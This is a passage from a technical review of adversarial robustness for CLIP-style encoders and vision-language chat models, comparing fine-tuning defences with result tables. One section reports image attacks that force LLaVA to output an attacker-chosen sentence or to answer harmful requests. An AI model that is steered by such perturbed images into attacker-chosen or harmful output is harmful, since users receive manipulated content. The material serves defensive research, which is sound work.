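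The proof compares an image with two texts. The noise changes the difference between the image's similarities to the two texts by a random amount with standard deviation √2·σ·d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension and d is the distance from the image to the midpoint of the texts. A smaller gap reduces d but not the original difference in similarity, which the noise has to overcome to change the nearest text. In the two-class example, d is 1.17 and the original difference is 0.02. With σ = 0.01, the random change has a standard deviation of 0.017, so the nearest text stays the same 89% of the time. Halving d raises this to 99%.

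The method that follows from the theorem needs no training. For classification, it works like this:

1. Compute the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, and take the vector between them.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the texts differ from one another, and remove those directions from the gap vector.
3. Move every text embedding towards the images along what remains.

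The second step guarantees that clean predictions do not change, but it can leave very little of the gap to close. A thousand ImageNet prompts embedded in 512 dimensions, as in the smaller CLIP models, would generally differ in all 512, leaving none of the gap to close. Chowers and colleagues propose an approximate version that ignores directions in which the texts vary only slightly. With the cut-off at 5% of the variance, this version lost less than 1% of accuracy on ImageNet and the captioned photographs of MS-COCO, and raised robustness to Gaussian noise by up to about 10%.

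They used the exact version to test several CLIP-type models on image classification and on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, averaging over 100 draws of noise. Robustness rose steadily as they closed the gap and fell when they widened it, while clean accuracy did not change. Closing the gap also improved robustness to several kinds of non-Gaussian noise and to rounding the embeddings to a small number of values, which can save storage.

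Rephrased prompts are a more realistic disturbance. Replacing "a photo of a" with a different template can reduce a CLIP-type model's accuracy by more than 6%. Across more than 400 templates, the changes in the text embeddings were almost completely correlated between dimensions, had a nonzero mean and had little component along the gap, so the theorem does not apply to them. Closing the gap still improved accuracy on A-OKVQA when the answers were reworded, which supports the method but leaves the reason for the improvement unexplained.

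### Noise in embeddings and attacks on pixels

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* claims in its CVPR 2026 abstract that a smaller gap protects against small, meaningless changes to the input. In the experiments, Chowers and colleagues changed the input only by rewording texts, and they did not attack any images.

Their theory implies that the exact version of the method cannot help against an attack on the pixels. They prove that moving all the text embeddings at right angles to the differences among them never changes which text is nearest to an image embedding. This also holds for adversarial images, so every attacked image gets the same label before and after the gap is closed, and robust accuracy does not change. The approximate version can change some labels, but the theory gives no reason to expect more corrections than new errors.

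The measured improvement comes from adding noise to the texts. A larger distance between image and text magnifies errors in the text embeddings, which matters to anyone who stores them at low precision. The usual attack on CLIP changes the image embedding while the text embeddings stay fixed.

As with pixels, a change in the attacker's chosen direction affects similarity far more than random noise of the same size. In the two-class example, moving u by 0.032 towards the wrong text removes the entire 0.02 difference in similarity. A random move of the same length in 512 dimensions typically changes that difference by less than 0.001.

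*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu et al., 2025) tests alignment against pixel attacks and reports that adversarial perturbations worsen the misalignment between images and texts. Its method, COLA, corrects this at test time, without training, by projecting onto a subspace and matching across several altered views of each image and text. COLA raised average accuracy under PGD on ImageNet and its variants by 6.7%. As with other test-time defences, the strength of this evidence depends on whether the attack differentiated through the whole procedure.

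### Adversarial path simplices

A second method from Dong's group explicitly uses derivatives at the clean image. In *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Dong, Koniusz and colleagues form a triangle, the "simplex" in the method's full name, from the clean image and two consecutive images on the path of an iterative attack. They want the model to resist every image inside the triangle because this region contains more information about the class boundary than the path alone.

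Drawing many images from each triangle would take a lot of compute. The method instead uses an upper bound derived by expanding the loss around the clean image. This bound depends on the Jacobian and the Hessian at that image. The result is equivalent to drawing infinitely many points uniformly from the triangle.

A simple case shows how a formula can replace the sampling. Let the corners be x, x + δ₁ and x + δ₂. If the loss is quadratic, with input gradient g and Hessian H at x, its average over the triangle is

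L(x) + ⅓ g·(δ₁ + δ₂) + (1/12)(δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂ + δ₂ᵀHδ₂).

The linear term does not vanish here as it does with Gaussian noise, because the points in the triangle all lie on the attacker's side of the image. Training on the average therefore penalises the gradient in the directions the attack used. Dong and colleagues' bound applies to CLIP's alignment loss and is more complicated than this formula.

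The method's reported robustness was the best of any at the time across 15 datasets and several vision-language tasks. Like other expansions around the clean image, the one it uses becomes unreliable if the curvature changes a lot within the triangle.

### Subspace alignment

TeCoA pulls each attacked image towards a single fixed prompt. Dong and colleagues found that the resulting model was less robust on images altered by ordinary data augmentation (automatic changes like those used to vary training images) than on the originals, and that the gap grew with the budget. In the subspace paper, they therefore align groups of images with groups of prompts.

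For each training image, the program makes 20 augmented copies and embeds all 21. It does the same with 21 wordings of the class prompt, such as "This is a picture of a lion". From each group, it computes a covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, which records the directions in which the embeddings mainly lie. It then replaces Σ with

ψ(Σ) = I − (I − Σ)^η, with η = 10.

This turns each eigenvalue λ into 1 − (1 − λ)¹⁰. An eigenvalue of 0.3 becomes 0.97 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.10, so the main directions count about equally and the minor ones nearly disappear. The result approximates a projection onto the subspace of the main directions. The distance between an image group and a prompt group is the Frobenius norm of the difference between their ψ matrices. A softmax over the negative squared distances gives the class probabilities used in training.

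The attack during training uses three PGD steps at 1/255. It applies the same perturbation to an image and all its copies, which cut the time per pass through ImageNet from 243 to 96 minutes on eight A100 GPUs and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.08 points. A second, very small perturbation alters the prompts. The loss includes the altered images from every step of the attack, along with a term that pulls each attacked group of images and prompts towards its clean counterpart. Training also pushes images away from negated prompts such as "This is not a photo of a lion".

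Fine-tuning changes only the image encoder. After training, the program discards the augmented copies, the extra prompts and the covariance matrices. What remains is an ordinary CLIP classifier, so standard attacks can test it without adaptation. The table shows how much each part adds to average accuracy over ImageNet and 14 other datasets at 1/255.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
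|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 38.91% | 37.62% |
| Subspaces in place of single embeddings | 57.11% | 41.20% | 39.29% |
| The same with images from every attack step | 58.64% | 42.54% | 40.73% |
| The same with attacked groups pulled to clean ones | 60.25% | 43.63% | 41.85% |
| The same with negated prompts (full method) | 61.70% | 43.88% | 42.18% |

The full method recovers about three-quarters of the clean accuracy that TeCoA lost. Under AutoAttack, it is 4.6 points more accurate than TeCoA and 4.1 points more accurate than the best of the other methods in the comparison. The gains over TeCoA were similar with a larger transformer (5.1 points) and a ResNet-50 (4.4 points).

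The subspaces matter more than the extra data. When Dong and colleagues compared the covariance matrices directly, without the function ψ, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.05%, only 1.4 points above TeCoA. Training still used all the copies, prompts and attack steps. Increasing the number of copies from 20 to 50 added 0.14 points and nearly doubled the training time.

The method helped less when most of the encoder was frozen. Visual prompt tuning trains only a set of extra input tokens, here about 92,000 parameters out of 86 million. With this tuning, the method reached 32.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 30.26% for TeCoA trained the same way. This fits the gradient formula, since the extra tokens can change the encoder's Jacobian only indirectly, through frozen weights.

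### Does subspace alignment lower the gradient?

Subspace alignment reduces differences between clean and attacked images instead of penalizing the input gradient directly. The two images are a finite distance apart, so if their outputs are similar, the average slope between them is small, but the slope at the clean image can still be large.

Dong and colleagues use a theorem to connect this with smoothness. Let κ be the model's largest rate of change in the neighbourhood of an image, and let Δ be the change in the correct class's probability at one step of the attack. Under the theorem, κ is at least Δ divided by the larger of the image and text budgets, and at most Δ divided by the smaller of the two step sizes. With their settings, a change of 0.3 in probability would put κ between 76.5 and 3,000.

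The lower bound is sound, because a model whose output changes by 0.3 over a distance of 1/255 must be at least that steep somewhere. The upper bound covers only the finite set of attacked points. It does not rule out a steeper direction that the three attack steps missed, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness against a stronger attack. The AutoAttack results are better evidence of robustness, but accuracy alone does not show how much of it comes from a smaller input gradient rather than from lower curvature or larger differences in similarity between classes.

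### Whether the later methods replaced the first

The subspace paper compares its method with TeCoA, PMG-FT and FARE. It cites the KDD method and adversarial path simplices but does not compare against them, so its tables do not show whether subspace alignment improves on the group's own earlier work. A direct comparison would need the same CLIP model, training budget and attacks.

The group has since studied other weaknesses of adversarial fine-tuning. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that aligning images with fixed text embeddings lowers both clean and robust accuracy, and that fine-tuned models are also vulnerable to attacks on broader categories, such as "mammal" instead of a single species. Finding a good balance between clean and robust accuracy usually takes several training runs with different settings. In *Tug-of-War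 No More*, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead add together the weight changes from separately fine-tuned models, which lets them adjust the balance without retraining.

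## How CLIP fine-tuning fares under larger perturbations and on new datasets

Adversarial fine-tuning protects CLIP mainly against changes no larger than those used in training. Dong and colleagues trained and tested their models with pixel changes of up to 1/255, a quarter of the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255, models trained at 1/255 lose at least three-quarters of their robust accuracy on new datasets. The choice of fine-tuning method affects robust accuracy much less than this increase in attack size.

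### The usual test

Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP on one dataset and then attack it on about 15 others. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) fine-tunes it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. The other datasets cover everyday objects, pets, flowers, aircraft, textures, satellite images and tissue samples. The attacker knows the classes and correct labels of each new task, while the defender must set the weights before knowing the task.

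These datasets are not equally new or informative. ImageNet counts as new in this test, although Tiny-ImageNet's pictures come from it. PCAM, the tissue dataset, has only two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% with or without an attack. One fine-tuned model scored 49.93% on clean PCAM images and 48.92% under attack, probably by guessing in this way, but the result still adds 3.3 points to its 15-dataset average.

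### Five ways to train the image encoder

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on this test. All five train CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and leave the text encoder unchanged.

The first is TeCoA, the standard method. PMG-AFT adds a term that keeps the attacked image's embedding close to the embeddings that the original and fine-tuned models give the clean image. Yu and colleagues' TGA-ZSR compares each image patch with the correct class's text embedding to map where the image matches the text. Attacks tend to shift this map to the background or another object, so the method penalises the distance between the fine-tuned model's map for the attacked image and the original model's map for the clean one. A second penalty keeps the two models' maps similar on clean images.

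FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²,

where φ is the fine-tuned image encoder and φ₀ the original one. If the clean embedding has not moved, this is approximately the largest value of ‖Jδ‖₂² within the budget, where J is the Jacobian of the embedding with respect to the pixels. FARE is thus a worst-case version of the penalty that compares outputs with and without random noise.

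Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when an image embedding moves, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most twice the distance moved, divided by the image embedding's original length. In the earlier two-class example, with similarities of 0.27 and 0.25, the prediction cannot change if the image embedding moves by less than 0.5% of its length.

SAFT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the fixed prompt with the five descriptions closest to the class name from a set written by a language model. It attacks the image's average similarity to these descriptions and trains on the perturbed image. Cosine similarity is linear in the scaled text embedding, so averaging over the five descriptions is the same as comparing the image with the mean of their scaled embeddings. The attack therefore works against a single new class vector.

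The motivation for the method comes from attacks on photographs of six kinds of animal. Attacks on the fixed prompt always lowered the image's similarity to that prompt, but lowered its similarity to richer descriptions for only 64.8% of images. This is only indirect evidence that the attacks were weak, because a classifier's answer also depends on the image's similarity to the other classes.

### From 1/255 to 4/255

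Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller image encoders, on Tiny-ImageNet for ten epochs, using two PGD steps per attack. The table gives average accuracies over the 15 other datasets. Its PGD results use 100 steps, and SAFT-L is the version whose descriptions come from a text-only language model.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
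|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 43.08% | 26.00% | 23.64% | 2.31% |
| PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 37.42% | 27.54% | 26.69% | 6.47% |
| FARE | 1/255 | 58.68% | 17.88% | – | – |
| TGA-ZSR | 1/255 | 54.58% | 31.50% | 28.89% | 7.13% |
| SAFT-L | 1/255 | 55.27% | 35.35% | 30.06% | 8.65% |

The four methods tested at perturbation budgets of both 1/255 and 4/255 lost between 76% and 91% of their robust accuracy at the larger budget. SAFT-L was still the best of them at 4/255, but its robust accuracy was below 10%.

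Even the 8.65% figure makes SAFT-L's protection at 4/255 look broader than it is. Four datasets of everyday objects (STL-10, Caltech-101, Caltech-256 and CIFAR-10) account for 84% of its accuracy summed over the 15 datasets. Its accuracy was 2.11% or less on nine of the datasets, and zero on the satellite and aircraft images.

SAFT-L's average lead over TGA-ZSR also depends on the attack and the number of descriptions used. It shrinks from 3.85 points under PGD to 1.17 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues tried every number of descriptions from one to ten and measured average robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and three of the test datasets. Accuracy was 45.35% with four descriptions, 53.21% with five and 48.62% with six. TGA-ZSR averaged 47.06% on the same four datasets, beating SAFT-L at half of the ten settings. Because Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions partly from results on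 datasets used in the final comparison, the reported gain is probably too high.

### Training at a larger budget

Training with larger perturbations improves robustness at 4/255 but lowers clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, on ImageNet for two epochs at either 2/255 or 4/255, with ten PGD steps per attack. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They tested each model on 13 other datasets with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks.

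| Method | Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 by 11.9 points for FARE and 4.9 for TeCoA, but lowered each method's clean accuracy by about six points. At either training budget, FARE's clean accuracy on the new datasets was about seven points higher than TeCoA's. On ImageNet, TeCoA was more accurate under attack (44.3% against 33.3% when both methods were trained and tested at 4/255) because it trains with ImageNet's labels.

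Results for the smaller encoder also suggest that the training budget matters a lot. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) trained TeCoA on ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and tested it at the same budget on eight datasets that Zhang and colleagues had also used. It averaged 20.78%. Zhang and colleagues' TeCoA model, trained at 1/255, averaged 3.1% on these datasets at 4/255. The comparison is not controlled, because Chopra and colleagues also used ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet, more attack steps in training, and a different test attack.

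The fine-tuning dataset can change the ranking of the methods. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison after one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, still with a perturbation size of 1/255, PMG-AFT had the highest robust accuracy on the 15 other datasets, at 32.78%. TeCoA had 31.29%, FARE 30.86%, SAFT-L 30.82% and TGA-ZSR 28.95%. TGA-ZSR was 5.5 points above TeCoA after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet but 2.3 points below it after fine-tuning on ImageNet. SAFT-L still had higher clean accuracy than PMG-AFT, at 63.14% against 54.99%.

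### Robustness in the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues looked for the layers that make a fine-tuned CLIP model robust. They replaced the original CLIP's layers, from front to back, with those of a FARE model and measured accuracy on Caltech-256 under a gradient-based attack at 4/255.

The original model scored 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of pixels into features, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first transformer block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little. On datasets unlike ImageNet, such as flowers, replacing the later layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the later layers combine features into the object categories of the training data.

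They also found that the embedding layer's filters responded more to broad shapes and less to fine detail, where much of an adversarial change lies, and that the first attention block produced nearly the same output for every picture. In the FARE model, the cosine similarity between the block's outputs for random images and for a plain white image averaged 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

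Insensitive early layers can reduce the effect of a pixel change before later layers amplify it. Noise injected throughout a network regularises these layers least, which suggests a weakness of feature noise as a defence for CLIP. But the replacement experiment always ran from front to back, so it shows that robust early layers can be enough but doesn't rule out gaining robustness by changing only later layers.

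### R-Adapt

Nie and colleagues turned these findings into R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. A Gaussian filter blurs the image slightly before it enters the network. In the first block, the method replaces the attention output h with

αA + βh,

where A is a fixed matrix called the anchor. With β = 0, the attention output no longer depends on the image at all. Information about the image still reaches later layers through the shortcut connection around the attention.

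The training-free form takes A from the original CLIP's response to a plain white image and sets β = −0.8, so its attention output still depends on the input image, but with the sign reversed. A second form takes A from a robust model such as FARE. The third, R-Adapt+, trains only A, using adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images. For comparison, Nie and colleagues trained TeCoA, TGA-ZSR and FARE on all of ImageNet at 4/255.

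The table gives averages over 16 datasets, including ImageNet. APGD-CE is the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Method | Clean | APGD-CE at 4/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.3% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt, training-free | 66.2% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
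| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

All forms of R-Adapt kept clean accuracy between 64% and 67%, compared with 49% to 56% for the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that defending CLIP doesn't require changing its later layers much.

The robustness figures are harder to trust. Nie and colleagues report that the training-free form slightly exceeds TeCoA, at 48.4% against 48.2%, but only under APGD-CE. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the lower of each model's PGD and APGD-CE results is the better estimate. This gives 39.2% for the training-free form and 48.2% for TeCoA, and reduces the lead of R-Adapt+ over FARE from 4.4 points to 0.7. APGD-CE is normally stronger than ordinary PGD, so its failure to reduce accuracy as much suggests that it did not converge on these models.

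The baselines also lose surprisingly little accuracy. TeCoA falls from 49.6% to 48.2% at 4/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA model fell from 54.2% to 31.9% at the same training and test budgets. The two groups used different sets of datasets, but that hardly explains the gap. If the attack was too weak, the 80.7% in the replacement experiment is also too high. The embedding layer probably still matters, since the same attack reduced the original CLIP's accuracy to zero.

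### The three-way conflict

Fine-tuning for a particular task also aims to raise accuracy on that task. Chopra and colleagues describe a conflict between three kinds of accuracy: on the task's own images, on the same classes after a shift in how the images look, and under attack. Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy on the task's own images but leaves the model with no robustness to attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning adds robustness but lowers accuracy on both the task's own images and the shifted ones.

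Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested it on three shifted versions of ImageNet (newly collected photographs, sketches, and artistic renditions) and on the eight new datasets. The adversarial methods used a perturbation budget of 4/255 in training, and the APGD-CE attacks used the same budget.

| Method | Clean: ImageNet | Clean: shifted | Clean: new datasets | Attacked: ImageNet | Attacked: new datasets |
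|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.35% | 55.58% | 59.31% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 55.98% | 57.21% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 37.18% | 38.75% | 24.40% | 20.78% |
| FARE | 47.38% | 38.47% | 44.66% | 13.94% | 19.01% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 41.63% | 45.18% | 26.80% | 22.00% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 54.41% | 59.61% | 25.44% | 21.10% |

GRACE, the method Chopra and colleagues propose, comes within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in accuracy on clean ImageNet images. It is about as robust as the best adversarial method, so its advantage over that method is in clean accuracy. They also report an "average adversarial" score of 22.44% for GRACE and 19.57% for PMG-AFT, but a quarter of that score is accuracy on unattacked photographs that are hard to classify. The other three quarters are accuracy under attack on ImageNet, its shifted versions and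 the new datasets, which averages 22.4% for GRACE and 22.6% for PMG-AFT.

On one set of hard photographs, ImageNet-A, GRACE scored 20.02%, well below the original CLIP's 32.69%, so it does not fully resolve the conflict.

### Flat minima and feature geometry

GRACE rests on a theoretical upper bound on the worst of the three risks, that is, the expected losses on ordinary, shifted and attacked images. Besides the training loss, the bound grows with the distance of the weights from their pretrained values, with the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, and with differences between the features of the three kinds of image. GRACE has one part for each:

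- Training only LoRA adapters limits how far the weights move.
- An attack on the weights, run together with the attack on the image, looks for small adapter-sized changes that raise the loss. Training against it favours flat minima, where small weight changes hardly affect the loss. The attack gets more freedom in layers with higher estimated curvature.
- A feature penalty compares an image's features under three conditions: clean, with attacked pixels, and with attacked weights. It measures the volume of the box that the three unit vectors span.

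A model at a flat minimum can still have a large input gradient, because a layer with a large weight and a small input is sensitive to changes in the input but not in the weight.

Chopra and colleagues' measurements do not separate the two effects either. The largest weight curvature was 46% of the ordinary fine-tuning value with GRACE and 51% with TeCoA, which does not attack the weights. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain GRACE's lead of nearly 22 points in clean ImageNet accuracy.

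The feature penalty can also miss large changes in the features. The volume is zero whenever two of the three vectors coincide, so if attacking the weights leaves the features unchanged, the penalty disappears even when attacking the pixels rotates them by 90 degrees. In an ablation, the feature penalty alone barely changed robustness. Most of the gain came with the weight attack, but that part also introduced training on attacked images, so the experiment does not show how much flatness contributed.

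Distance from the pretrained weights predicts accuracy on new datasets less well than Chopra and colleagues suggest. TeCoA moved the weights by 47% of their original length and GRACE by 9%, which fits their account. But ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 38% and lost only two points of accuracy on the new datasets, while PMG-AFT moved them by 13% and lost 14 points.

### Robust encoders in multimodal chat models

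LLaVA, a chat model that answers questions about images, passes the output of a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model. A developer can therefore replace the encoder without retraining the rest, though this works best if the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same embeddings as the original. LLaVA uses both the direction and the length of an embedding, and FARE preserves both, while TeCoA constrains only the direction.

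Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. With the original CLIP, the average fell from 76.2 on clean images to 1.0 under attacks at 4/255. It fell from 65.0 to 26.3 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and from 55.2 to 24.0 with TeCoA. The encoders' robustness therefore carries over to the chat model, as does some of their loss in clean performance.

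They also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original encoder, on 2% of them with FARE trained at 2/255, and on none with FARE trained at 4/255. Each attempt used 10,000 steps, because 500 steps had made the attack look much weaker.

Images can also push a chat model into answering harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA answered 12 of 40 such requests with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. Images attacked with a budget of 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 and 15, and a budget of 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23. FARE's protection therefore weakened again as the budget grew. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary.

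In 2026, Nie and colleagues tested the idea against newer attacks and on newer models. They added R-Adapt+ to the image encoders of LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, whose encoder has a different design, and trained a separate anchor for each. The attack changed images by up to 16/255 to make the model misidentify one object. Captioning accuracy is the share of captions that still named the original object.

| Budget used to train the anchor | LLaVA, attacked | Qwen3-VL, attacked |
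|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 38.7% | 76.7% |
| 8/255 | 64.3% | 73.3% |
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 75.3% |

Both models kept at least 99% of their clean captioning accuracy. LLaVA, like the CLIP classifiers, needed a training budget close to the attacker's, while Qwen3-VL's accuracy hardly depended on the training budget. The scores measure only whether the answer names one object, which is narrower than Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison of whole captions.

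## The pretrained model that fine-tuning starts from

Adversarial fine-tuning can start from an ordinary pretrained model, such as CLIP, or from a robust one, which was pretrained on adversarial examples. Starting from a robust model matters most when the new dataset is small or most of the pretrained weights stay frozen. With the usual training recipe, an ordinary model can even end up unable to classify clean images.

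### Ordinary and robust starting points

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) adapted image transformers to new tasks in six ways: full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, visual prompt tuning, linear probing (which trains only the final linear classifier) and bias tuning (which trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs). All six used seven PGD steps at 8/255. The robust starting models had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255.

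The table gives the accuracy that Hua and colleagues measured for a ViT-B under ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ordinary start | CIFAR-10: CLIP start | CIFAR-10: robust start | Caltech-256: ordinary start | Caltech-256: CLIP start | Caltech-256: robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.45% | 45.26% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 5.29% | 36.68% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 28.51% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 6.60% | 46.51% |
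| LoRA | 47.68% | 41.01% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 4.86% | 45.16% |
| Bias tuning | 31.19% | 32.06% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 4.95% | 47.19% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 31.40% | 24.87% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 4.86% | 46.79% |
| Linear probing | 0.21% | 0.00% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 0.54% | 48.22% |

The chain rule shows why linear probing fails to make an ordinary pretrained model robust. The input gradient of the loss is JᵀWᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input, W holds the classifier's weights, and p − y is the prediction error. Linear probing trains W but cannot change J, so the features remain as sensitive to the input as before. Methods between linear probing and full fine-tuning can change J only through a small number of added or unfrozen parameters.

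Full fine-tuning depends less on the starting model. On CIFAR-10, which has about 50,000 training images, the robust starting model added 1.2 points for the ViT-B and 7.3 for a Swin-B. On Caltech-256, which has fewer than 15,000, it added 11 and 14 points. The larger training set may partly explain the smaller gains on CIFAR-10, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Inherited and added robustness

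To measure how much robustness survives from pretraining, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust models on clean images only. On Caltech-256, the Swin-B had 47.10% accuracy under attack after linear probing but only 0.16% after full fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning raised these figures to 54.47% and 49.13%.

Full adversarial fine-tuning reached about 49% robustness from a robustly pretrained model but only 34.77% from an ordinary Swin-B, so about 14 of the 49 points depended on the robust start. Hua and colleagues therefore overstate the contribution of the adversarial examples used in fine-tuning when they conclude that full fine-tuning gets 99% of its final robustness from them. Fine-tuning on clean images erases the inherited robustness, but adversarial fine-tuning evidently preserves some of it.

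Linear probing does well when the pretrained features already suit the new task. It was the most robust of the six methods on Caltech-256 and the least robust on CIFAR-10. Across 51 models on five datasets, its robustness relative to full fine-tuning correlated strongly (0.896) with its relative clean accuracy after ordinary training.

The pretrained model's robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in pretraining. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, the linear-probed Swin-B had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the pretraining budget, which was higher than any of the other five methods. At 8/255, it had 30.9% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for adapters.

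### Why the initial classifier matters

A new task has new classes, so the final classifier usually starts from random weights. The gradient that reaches the features is Wᵀ(p − y), where W is the classifier's weight matrix, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. When W is random, this gradient initially has little relation to the differences between the classes. In full fine-tuning, the first updates therefore change the robust features to fit a classifier that is still nearly random.

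Hua and colleagues avoid this with robust linear initialisation. They first train only the classifier, using adversarial examples, and then continue with full fine-tuning or one of the other methods. For the Swin-B with full fine-tuning, this raised average PGD accuracy over five datasets from 40.04% to 46.25%, and average clean accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01%. Adapters, LoRA and bias tuning gained between 0.5 and 2.2 points under PGD.

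Most of the average gain for full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy under PGD rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.6 points. The dog images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained model had probably seen many of them. The second stage of training also left clean accuracy (91.55%) and accuracy under AutoAttack at both budgets the same as after linear probing. That stage used a tenth of the learning rate used with a randomly initialized classifier, so the gain seems to come from leaving the robust features almost unchanged.

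The initial classifier can also be trained on clean images, which takes less compute than adversarial training. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning from a clean-trained classifier reached 52.85% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.13% from a random classifier and 55.42% from an adversarially trained one.

### Failed transfers and a gradual budget

Most public pretrained models are not robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) studied full adversarial fine-tuning from such models. With a training perturbation budget of only 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and in extreme cases clean accuracy fell below 5%.

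They trace these failures to a delay in learning the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on a dataset of aircraft variants. Training lasted 50 epochs, so a long delay left little time to learn. Longer delays were associated with more severe failures, with a correlation of over 90%.

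The delay may occur because a network with steep features can learn to give every image the same probabilities more easily than it can learn robust features. Such a model is useless as a classifier, but an attack can't change its outputs. When a Swin-B trained on the car images, its clean and adversarial losses stayed nearly equal for the first 20 epochs, so the attack was hardly changing the outputs, probably because they hardly depended on the image.

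Ngnawé and colleagues' remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and raises the training budget gradually:

- For the first 12 epochs, ε is zero.
- From epoch 12 to epoch 37, ε rises in a straight line to its target.
- For the remaining epochs, ε stays at the target.

With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 20 is (20 − 12)/25 of the target, or about 1.3/255. The table compares results under this schedule and under a fixed budget of 4/255, averaged over six ordinary pretrained models, two of them from CLIP. The attack was APGD-CE with ten steps.

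| Dataset | Fixed budget: clean | Fixed budget: attacked | Schedule: clean | Schedule: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37% | 3.47% | 69.23% | 29.82% |
| Cars | 25.73% | 14.22% | 82.43% | 45.33% |
| Birds | 47.24% | 23.56% | 77.39% | 34.60% |
| Dogs | 46.00% | 18.82% | 70.82% | 21.50% |
| Caltech-256 | 65.42% | 43.00% | 81.02% | 48.93% |

At 8/255, the fixed budget gave average clean accuracy below 5% on aircraft and cars, while the schedule gave 64.83% and 77.25%. With the schedule, average accuracy under attack ranged from 8.59% on dogs to 33.55% on Caltech-256. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the Swin-B fine-tuned with the schedule by at most 1.2 points in the four cases where Ngnawé and colleagues ran it.

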